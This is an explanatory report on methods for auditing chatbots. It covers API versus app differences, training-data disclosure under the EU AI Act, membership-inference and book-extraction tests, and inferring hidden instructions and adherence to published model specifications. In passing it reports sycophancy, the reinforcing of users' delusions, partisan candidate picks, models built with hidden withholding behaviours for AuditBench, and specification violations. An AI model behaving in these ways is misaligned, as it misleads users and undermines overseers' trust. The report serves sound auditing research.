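Each question was asked five times through the API and five times through the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Consistency, the chance that two runs of a question were both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat interface.

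Some individual gaps were far larger. In a sycophancy test that used two opposite versions of a personal dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side in both versions 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat interface than through the API. Switching between the API and the chat interface could also change which model scored higher. On the social bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%).

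Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat interface using the API's settings. They added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests for five models. This brought consistency close to the level of the chat interface, but the average absolute accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and similar settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how long the model reasoned had an effect in only one of eight tests.

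The experiment can't establish what causes the gap. The companies may have served slightly different models under the same name, and the circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date. Whatever the cause, a result from the API is evidence only about the API until a comparison shows that it also holds in the app.

Auditors can't correct for the difference between ChatGPT and API answers with a fixed adjustment, because its direction changes. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 patients' questions to OpenAI models three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder to read with GPT-5.4. The medical content differed less than the style.

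Pu and colleagues also separated the effect of the surface from chance. With GPT-5.4, two answers from the same surface shared 17–18% of their cited web pages, compared with 10.9% for answers from different surfaces. Changing the surface therefore lowered the overlap by about 7 percentage points, but most of the disagreement occurred even when the surface stayed the same.

Long conversations can produce larger gaps between a model's behaviour in the API and in the chat interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas through 20 exchanges. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was nearly twice as intense in the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5's was more intense in the chat interface, but the difference was smaller. OpenAI had described both API versions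 as suitable for evaluating the chat models. The study included only 14 conversations for each model in each setting, partly because research assistants had to copy every message into the chat interface by hand.

A third option is a commercial scraper that collects what the public website displays. Grossman checked one by comparing its results for 100 queries with those from a signed-in browser. The sources in AI Overviews were as similar between the browser and the scraper as between two scrapes, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.67 in both cases. This supports using the scraper for AI Overviews, but auditors would need to repeat the check for any other product.

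### A dispute over voting information

Which surface to test became a public dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots and AI search products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

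Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found large gaps on some tasks. Their average gap of 3.4 points is far too small to explain the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, but they did not test voting questions. The strength of the reply depends on the size of the second test. If the non-profit had asked 50 questions on each surface and found error rates of about 33% on both, the margin of error for the difference would be about 18 points, so the true rate on the website could be substantially lower. The auditor could have avoided most of this argument by using the web interface for the main test, or by sending every question to both surfaces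 on the same day.

### Memory and user history

Testing a chatbot with new accounts and memory switched off shows the answers a first-time user would get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared such answers with those real users received. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 questions into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their APIs, with no history or memory.

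Real users' sessions produced much more varied answers than the API runs did. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but in 35% of answers in users' accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' sessions produced all four answers, including some that never appeared in the API runs.

Personalisation is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the users' questions also went through the chat interface, which can change answers even with memory off. To measure the effect of memory, an auditor could ask each volunteer to submit a question three times in the same app, once with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two memory-off answers would show how much answers vary without memory, as the duplicate accounts did for search results in the audit of Google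 search.

Recruiting hundreds of users for every audit is expensive, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated them. They placed either another person's old chats or a short profile of an invented user before each question. Answers varied less with the old chats than with real accounts, but tended to vary more with the profiles. Like synthetic accounts on a feed, simulated profiles can show that an answer depends on the user, but not how often real people receive it.

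Simulated chat histories uncovered behaviour that ordinary API tests missed. When given one, GPT-4o mini answered 23% of 514 exam questions in at least one way that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. Some of these cases must be due to chance, because an answer with a 5% probability is absent from ten runs about 60% of the time. A second set of ten runs without a history would have shown how many were due to chance.

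### Checking a language model that grades the answers

When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes can look like changes in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot always answers correctly but in slightly different words, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of these answers at random. Two runs will then appear to disagree in 9.5% of answer pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), more than four times the consistency gap that Wang and colleagues measured between the API and the chat interface.

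Extracting the items from a list is easier than judging whether a page supports a claim. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had two people check 180 of the lists that GPT-4.1 mini had extracted, who found no mistakes in the first item of any list. For the harder task, Xu and colleagues checked 20 of the grader's verdicts in each of five categories, and human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100.

This kind of check is strongest for the categories where it found problems and weakest for the largest ones. The grader rated 89% of all claims as supported, but reviewers checked only 40 of those verdicts. Both errors were among those 40, and both made a claim look better supported than it was. If 5% of the claims rated as supported were unsupported, the overall share of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. The model that split the answers into claims also missed about 17% of the facts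 in a test sample, so the grader never rated them.

Reviewers can also miss grading errors if they check only some kinds of grades. Wang and colleagues inspected 1,280 graded answers and agreed with 98.7% of the grades. But apart from a random sample for one benchmark, they inspected only answers that the grader had marked wrong or could not read. Checking only those answers can reveal correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked correct.

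People disagree about how to grade some behaviour. In the study of delusional conversations, the correlation between two human graders' scores was only 0.41 across the eight types of behaviour. Each agreed more closely with GPT-5, which also graded the conversations, than with the other person. GPT-5 could still have been wrong, because a grader that applies the same standard every time can agree better with two inconsistent people than they do with each other. It was also grading conversations with a closely related model. Kirgis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions whichever grader they used, which is more reassuring.

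The validation steps for video labels also apply here, with separate error rates for each chatbot and access surface. Audits of chatbots call for some further precautions:

1. Remove the names of the chatbot and access surface from the answers, along with formatting that would give them away.
2. Include answers that the model marked as correct in the sample that people check.
3. Grade some answers twice, to measure how often the grader contradicts itself.
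4. Repeat the grading with a model from another company and report any conclusion that changes.

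## Finding out what a model was trained on

A newspaper that suspects a company trained its chatbot on the paper's archive can check what the company has disclosed about its training data, or test the model for traces of particular articles. Disclosures mostly describe broad kinds of data. Tests can look for a single text, but the more sensitive ones need access that few companies give.

### What companies have to disclose

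Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the training data. For models released before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what companies must include:

| Kind of data | What the company must disclose | What it may leave out |
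|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images | The names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and of what type | Who licensed it |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Web pages it collected itself | Its crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and the other 90% of domains |
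| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | How much |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it | The data itself |

The company only has to report the total amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so one company could have used up to 10,000 times as much text as another in the same range. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises such broad ranges for leaving considerable room for ambiguity.

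If the newspaper's domain is on the list, the publisher knows that the company trained on some of its pages, but not which ones. If the domain is missing, the company may still have used the newspaper, because its pages could come from an unlisted domain or a public dataset. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer rights holders' questions about unlisted domains. Its AI Office, which enforces the rule, will not check whether a company used a particular work. The summary also doesn't have to cover pages that a chatbot looks up while answering.

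### How the published summaries have fared

Researchers who searched in January 2026 found only five summaries. The AI Office gained the power to fine companies on 2 August, and by 7 August the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

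No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Each version covers a different collection period, so the newspaper couldn't check whether its articles were in the one a company used. Some of the wording was also noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain filters.

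By early December the count had risen to 80, according to AIAL's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL had graded 64 of the summaries. Small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative did best, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AIAL also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The grades and the list are AIAL's own judgements, and some of the missing summaries may not be required. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own if it is a modified version of Luna.

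Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

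California's law, AB 2013, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including copyrighted material, personal information and synthetic data. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

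OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all met the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. But *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds that OpenAI's summary names only broad sources, such as the public internet, licensed datasets and user data. Copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. In March, a federal court refused to suspend the law, and xAI has appealed.

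Orr argues that even a complete list of sources would not explain why a company chose them. An auditor asking why a chatbot neglects regional news, for instance, would also need to know how the crawler selects pages. This objection is fair if the goal is to explain the model's behaviour, but the newspaper would still learn a great deal from a complete list.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

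*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) compares companies' disclosures beyond the legal minimum. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was 41. On five indicators about the training data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, companies averaged 15%, and eight scored zero. On twelve about how they acquired the data, they averaged 31%. OpenAI scored 8% on acquisition and zero on properties.

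IBM scored 100% on both and was the only company to name its licensed data sources. This suggests much of the secrecy is a choice, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from openness than a company with a popular chatbot.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall alone doesn't show that companies became more secretive. More than half of the indicators were new, and the researchers had made several others stricter. They also had to search for public information on six companies that did not submit a report. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are accurate.

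### Five tests and the access they need

Auditors who can't rely on disclosures can test the model:

| Test | Question it addresses | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages | Can the model reproduce this text? | Outputs | The original text |
| Planted markers | Did the training data include pages with this random text? | Usually probabilities | A marker published before training |
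| Membership inference | Did the company train on this document? | Probabilities, and ideally comparison models | Similar documents that it did not use |
| Dataset inference | Did the company train on this collection? | Probabilities for many documents | Unpublished documents of the same kind |
| Order test | Did the company train on this dataset file? | Probabilities for long texts | A dataset in an arbitrary order |

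"Probabilities" here means the likelihood the model assigns to each token of a text the auditor supplies. Companies with closed chatbots rarely disclose these numbers, so researchers run most of these tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Reproducing long passages

A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word was almost certainly trained on it. If a model that had never seen an article could guess each token correctly half the time, its chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The calculation fails for predictable text, such as a software licence or a list of countries. The auditor also has to switch off web search, or the chatbot could copy the article from a website.

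In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They counted only long blocks of text nearly identical to the original. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure is poor evidence that it had memorised less of the book.

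With an open-weight model, the auditor can calculate the chance that the model will produce a passage by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, without generating any text. A 50-token passage has at least an even chance only if its tokens have a probability of at least about 98.6% on average. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used this method in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book had at least an even chance, compared with 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

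A reproduced passage doesn't show where the company got it. People quote Harry Potter all over the web, and other sites may have copied the newspaper's articles. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found texts that a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them, partly because near-copies remained in the data.

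### Planting markers before training

A publisher can prepare for a future test by hiding a random string of characters in its web pages. The method works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. Choose one by lot, publish it on many pages and keep the other 999 secret.
3. After the company releases a model, obtain the probability that the model gives each string.
4. Check whether the published string has the highest probability.

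If the company did not train on the pages, the published string is no more likely to come first than any other, so the chance of a false positive is 1 in 1,000. The auditor doesn't need to know anything else about the training data, because the lottery in step 2 makes the strings comparable.

The method works only if the marker appears many times in the training data. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied long random codes already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sentences in the training data of a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters. Even long sentences repeated 1,000 times gave an AUROC of only 0.75, where 0.5 is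 no better than guessing. Companies routinely remove duplicate text before training, which may also remove the markers. The method also doesn't work for an archive that a company copied before the markers were added.

### Membership inference and the base-rate problem

Membership inference tries to determine whether a company trained its model on a particular document. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data, so the simplest test flags documents with a high average probability. This also flags clichés and boilerplate, which any model can easily predict. One improvement, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens in a document, because text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities. Another compares the probabilities with those from a second model.

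Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms when few documents are true cases. Suppose a company trained on 100 of a newspaper's 10,000 articles. A test detects 20% of the articles the company used and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct flags = 100 × 0.20 = 20

false flags = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

The test flags 119 articles, but only 20 of the flags (17%) are correct. For 95% to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. If the company had used 5,000 of the articles instead, the original test would produce 1,000 correct flags and 50 false ones, making 95% correct. The auditor usually doesn't know which case applies, because the number of articles used is part of what they are trying to find out.

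Actual tests of large models are often weaker than the one in this example. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested open models whose training data is public in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Most methods barely beat guessing, probably because these models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only once or a few times.

The most powerful approach is to train many comparison models, some with the document and some without it, and check which group the audited model resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues did this with models of up to 1 billion parameters. The test did better than guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. A newspaper could not afford to train dozens of copies of a leading chatbot,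 and it wouldn't have the rest of the training data.

### Why many reported successes failed

Several earlier papers had reported much better results. To evaluate a test, researchers need documents they know were in the training data and others they know were not. When the training data is secret, the easiest way to find the second group is to take documents written after the model's release. But old and new documents differ in many ways that have nothing to do with training.

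WikiMIA, a popular set of test documents, has this flaw. Its "used" documents are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, and its "unused" ones are about events from 2023 onwards. A program can sort most of them correctly by looking for dates in the text.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers that tried to identify training documents from their text alone, without access to a model. On WikiMIA, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, their classifier detected more than 90% of the documents labelled as training data, while the best published membership test detected about 43%. Blind classifiers also did better on the other published sets they examined, where the training and non-training documents differed in dates, vocabulary or style. The published scores therefore could not show that the tests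 had detected anything about training.

Before trusting a membership test, an auditor should check whether a blind classifier can tell the two groups apart. If it can, the comparison is invalid. If it can't, that is reassuring, but a better classifier might still succeed.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To prove that a company trained on a document, an auditor has to know how often the test would flag that document if the company had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require a copy of the model trained without the document, which only the company could produce. The researchers accept two kinds of evidence as sound: reproduced passages that are too long to arise by chance, and markers chosen at random.

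### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. Suppose training on a document raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A document the company used would then outscore an unused one only 53% of the time. But if the auditor compares 2,000 documents of each kind, the difference between the average scores is:

0.1 × √(2,000 / 2) ≈ 3.2 standard errors

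Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 attempts.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They computed many membership scores for each document, used half the documents to learn which scores were informative, and ran the final comparison on the other half. On parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, the method distinguished data the models had trained on from data they had not, with no false positives.

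The Pile comes with a randomly chosen set of unused documents, but a newspaper has to find its own. Using unpublished drafts can mislead, because the published articles have been edited. If editing alone raises the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the test will give the same 3.2 standard errors for a model that never saw the archive, and a larger sample will make this false result look more convincing. A publisher could avoid the problem by planning ahead and withholding a random selection of finished articles from publication.

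### Testing whether a model prefers the published order

Some datasets have an arbitrary order, such as a list of exam questions that someone shuffled before publishing it. A model has no basis for assigning that order a higher probability than any other unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*:

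1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives the whole text.
2. Do the same for 99 random orders of the same questions.
3. Count how many random orders score at least as high as the published one.

p = (1 + random orders that score at least as high) / (1 + random orders tested)

If the published order beats all 99 random orders, p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If the model had not trained on the file, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to come first, so the published one would do so 1% of the time. If three random orders beat the published one, p is 0.04.

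For this test, the auditor must compare the probabilities the model assigns to the same questions in 100 different orders, most of which the model would never write on its own. With ordinary outputs, the auditor could only check whether the model recites the next question, which requires much stronger memorisation.

A test by Oren and colleagues could detect datasets of 1,000 examples that appeared only a few times in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They ran it on well-known open models and found little evidence of widespread training on benchmark questions. A company can defeat the test by shuffling the examples before training, so a negative result is weak evidence that the questions were absent. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the benchmarks it uses to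 advertise its models.

The order test wouldn't suit the newspaper's archive, because articles in date order follow the course of events. A model could assign that order a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on any of the articles.

### What counts as proof

The kinds of evidence a publisher might collect differ greatly in strength:

| Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| The company admits using the text, or its training records list it | Proof |
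| The model reproduces a long, distinctive passage with search switched off | Proof that the training data contained the text or a near-copy, but not that it came from the newspaper |
| A randomly chosen marker beats 999 secret alternatives | Proof at a known error rate that the company used pages carrying the marker |
| The published order of a shuffled dataset beats 999 random ones | Proof of the same kind for the dataset |
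| A collection scores higher than unpublished documents | Suggestive, unless chance decided which documents to withhold |
| One document has a high membership score | Weakly suggestive |
| The company's crawler appears in the newspaper's server logs | Shows that the company visited the pages, not that it trained on them |
| The chatbot knows facts from an article, or says it has read the newspaper | Very weak, because other sites report the same facts and chatbots make false statements about their own training |

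Finding no trace of an article is much weaker evidence than finding one. In the base-rate example, a negative result lowers the chance that the article is in the training data only from 1% to 0.8%. Passage tests can miss training data because models memorise few of the texts that appear in it only once, and because companies train chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text or filter it out.

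A model trained on a book may reproduce very little of it. Meta trained Llama models on books by Kadrey and other authors, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which a US court decided in June 2025. Even tests designed to make Llama reproduce its training data produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books.

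## Inferring a chatbot's hidden instructions and alignment policy

When a chatbot refuses to quote a newspaper article, the user can't tell why. The model may have learned to refuse in training, the company may have instructed it to, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. If the chatbot says no such article exists, its search may have missed it. An auditor has to work out which of these caused the response before making claims about the company's policy.

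### Telling the layers apart

The operator is the company that runs the chatbot, which may have built the model itself or rented it from a developer.

| Layer | What it is | A comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | What the model learned to say, refuse or favour | The behaviour persists with search off and under different operators |
| Hidden instructions | Text the operator places before every conversation, also called the system prompt | The behaviour changes when the same model runs in another product, or through the API with the auditor's own instructions |
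| Filters | Separate programs that block or redirect requests or answers | The behaviour disappears in a version without the filter |
| Retrieved sources | Pages the chatbot finds by searching | The behaviour changes with search off |

Occasionally a company offers the same model with and without certain filters. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, these two Anthropic products are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers, programs that flag certain requests. If Mythos answers a question that Fable refuses under the same instructions, the classifiers are the likely cause.

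Comparing a chatbot's responses across languages gives weaker evidence about what causes a refusal. A filter that matches English phrases may miss the same request in Finnish, while an instruction not to discuss elections should apply in both languages. But a model's training may differ between languages, so a refusal that occurs only in English could come from either the filter or the training.

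A chatbot's hidden instructions and its training can also each produce the same refusal. If the chatbot still refuses after the auditor removes the instructions, its training is enough to cause the refusal, but the instructions may have forbidden the answer too.

Auditors need to test separately how web search affects a chatbot's answers. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo told Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was not just naming the likely winner. But Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of the conservative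 group Turning Point Action in 23%. These sources may have pushed Grok towards Republicans, or a leaning in the model may have shaped its searches. To help separate these explanations, an auditor could repeat the questions with search off, then give both models the same set of pages.

Retrieved sources can also introduce partisan material even if the model itself has no leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

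### Matched prompts

Matched-prompt testing applies the method of paired housing discrimination tests to chatbots. The auditor writes two prompts that differ only in the group, party or country they name.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot protects the government of Norway from criticism. The auditor writes 400 requests for critical speeches, each with one version about Norway and one about Sweden. The chatbot refuses only the version about Norway in 40 pairs and only the version about Sweden in 15. It treats both versions alike in the other 345 pairs, so those pairs don't help to show which country it favours.

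If the country made no difference, the 55 unequal pairs should split roughly in half. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split, where b and c are the two counts:

McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a statistic this large less than once in 1,000 attempts (p < 0.001). The refusal rate is about 6 percentage points (25/400) higher for Norway, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 10 points.

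The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If 25 of the 40 Norwegian refusals came from different wordings of a request about whaling, the remaining unequal pairs would split 15 to 15. The chatbot might then have a filter against descriptions of killing animals and no policy on Norway. Norway hunts whales and Sweden doesn't, so the whaling prompts were not properly matched. Auditors should therefore check whether a result holds when they leave out each topic in turn. They also need to repeat the prompts, since answers vary from run to run.

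Even careful pairs can differ in more than one way. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a dataset that earlier researchers had used to test models for bias against African American English. It pairs tweets in that dialect with versions that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers were instructed to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often removed swear words without being asked. In more than 10% of the pairs found by searching for common swear words, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. A model that responded worse to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing or informality.

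Harvey and colleagues generated prompts in several dialects, using language features that linguists had documented. They found that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised dialects, and that typing errors made the problem worse.

### Measuring political slant

Few voters order a chatbot to pick a candidate without hedging, so Convovo's results are weak evidence of what most people receive. Princeton University researchers tested more ordinary use with 160 ChatGPT users in five states during the last four days before the midterms (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours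 the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

Each person also asked twice with memory off, so the researchers could subtract the ordinary variation between answers. An answer with memory on differed from one with memory off by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. Answers with memory on also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

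These preliminary results suggest that personalisation has a small effect. They do not show whether ChatGPT leans one way for everybody, because a leaning present in both settings would cancel out. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers. This supports OpenAI's objection that Convovo's test, which used the API, did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

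Researchers can look for a general leaning by comparing a model's texts with the positions of political parties. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues. The team collected just over 148,000 texts, about three for every combination of model, task and issue, classified each as positive, negative or neutral, and compared it with the parties' positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports no clear preference for any party, although Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. An average position near the middle can hide opposite leanings on different issues, and the middle of Swedish politics may not be the middle elsewhere.

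### Testing for suppressed topics

To test whether a chatbot suppresses a topic, an auditor can ask about it and about similar topics, then compare how often the chatbot refuses, changes the subject or leaves out important facts. The result can depend on where the auditor asks. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains how independent evaluators of Claude Fable 5 ran into this problem by accident. Anthropic's filter stopped flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, while evaluators using the API received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. An auditor who counted refusals could therefore find a topic blocked in the API but apparently open in the app.

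Suppression by the model itself is harder to confirm, because an auditor rarely knows the right answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created models with known hidden behaviours. One set withheld information when users might harm animals. An automated auditor that could only chat with these models identified the behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts. This is encouraging, but the auditor was told that each model had a hidden behaviour, and it could make ten guesses.

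### Audits against a company's published rules

Some companies publish a specification of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with cultivating a model's judgement. Judgement is harder to audit because reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer departs from the document.

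Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, counts OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies to have published such specifications. The legal duties he describes are narrow:

- Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their specifications to the AI Office. They may also have to document how well their models follow any rules connected to systemic risks, such as a rule against manipulating users.
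- A US executive order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and "transparent about ideological judgments". Agencies can ask sellers what they did that would affect accuracy.

Under both duties, information goes to governments, so neither gives an outside auditor a right to see a chatbot's hidden instructions. Chan proposes that companies publish their system prompts and regularly report how well their models follow the specifications.

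Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, show how an outsider can test a specification:

1. Split the document into separate statements. They obtained 46 from OpenAI's, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from an older set of Google rules.
2. Have a language model invent situations that test each statement and write prompts for them. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", one situation involved a student who had failed an exam.
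3. Select 20 prompts per statement, for a total of 2,360, and have people check a sample.
4. Collect the audited model's answers.
5. Have a judge model decide whether each answer follows the statement.

In the main comparison, each company's own models judged its answers. Anthropic's models departed from the rules in about 18% of cases, OpenAI's in 24% and Google's in 36%. The Google figure is the least informative because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

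Some of the departures came from badly worded rules. One OpenAI rule told models to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in model specifications by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. Three judge models checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's specification. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least one of the five models violated the specification in 23.9% of cases, and all five did in 1.1%. Among requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, all five violated it 5.1% of the time. When every model violates the specification in a different way,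 the rules may contradict each other and leave no acceptable answer.

The judges' own disagreements had a much larger effect. For the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

Two audits from 2026 cover newer models. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes adversarial conversations designed to test 205 rules from Anthropic's document and 197 from OpenAI's, with a second check of every flagged conversation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's own test, which contains 596 short, everyday conversations. Researchers reviewed every prompt and its marking guide. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was at least 6.

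| Audit | Model | Departure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.6% |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-4o | 28% |
| | GPT-5 Thinking | 11% |
| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 13% |

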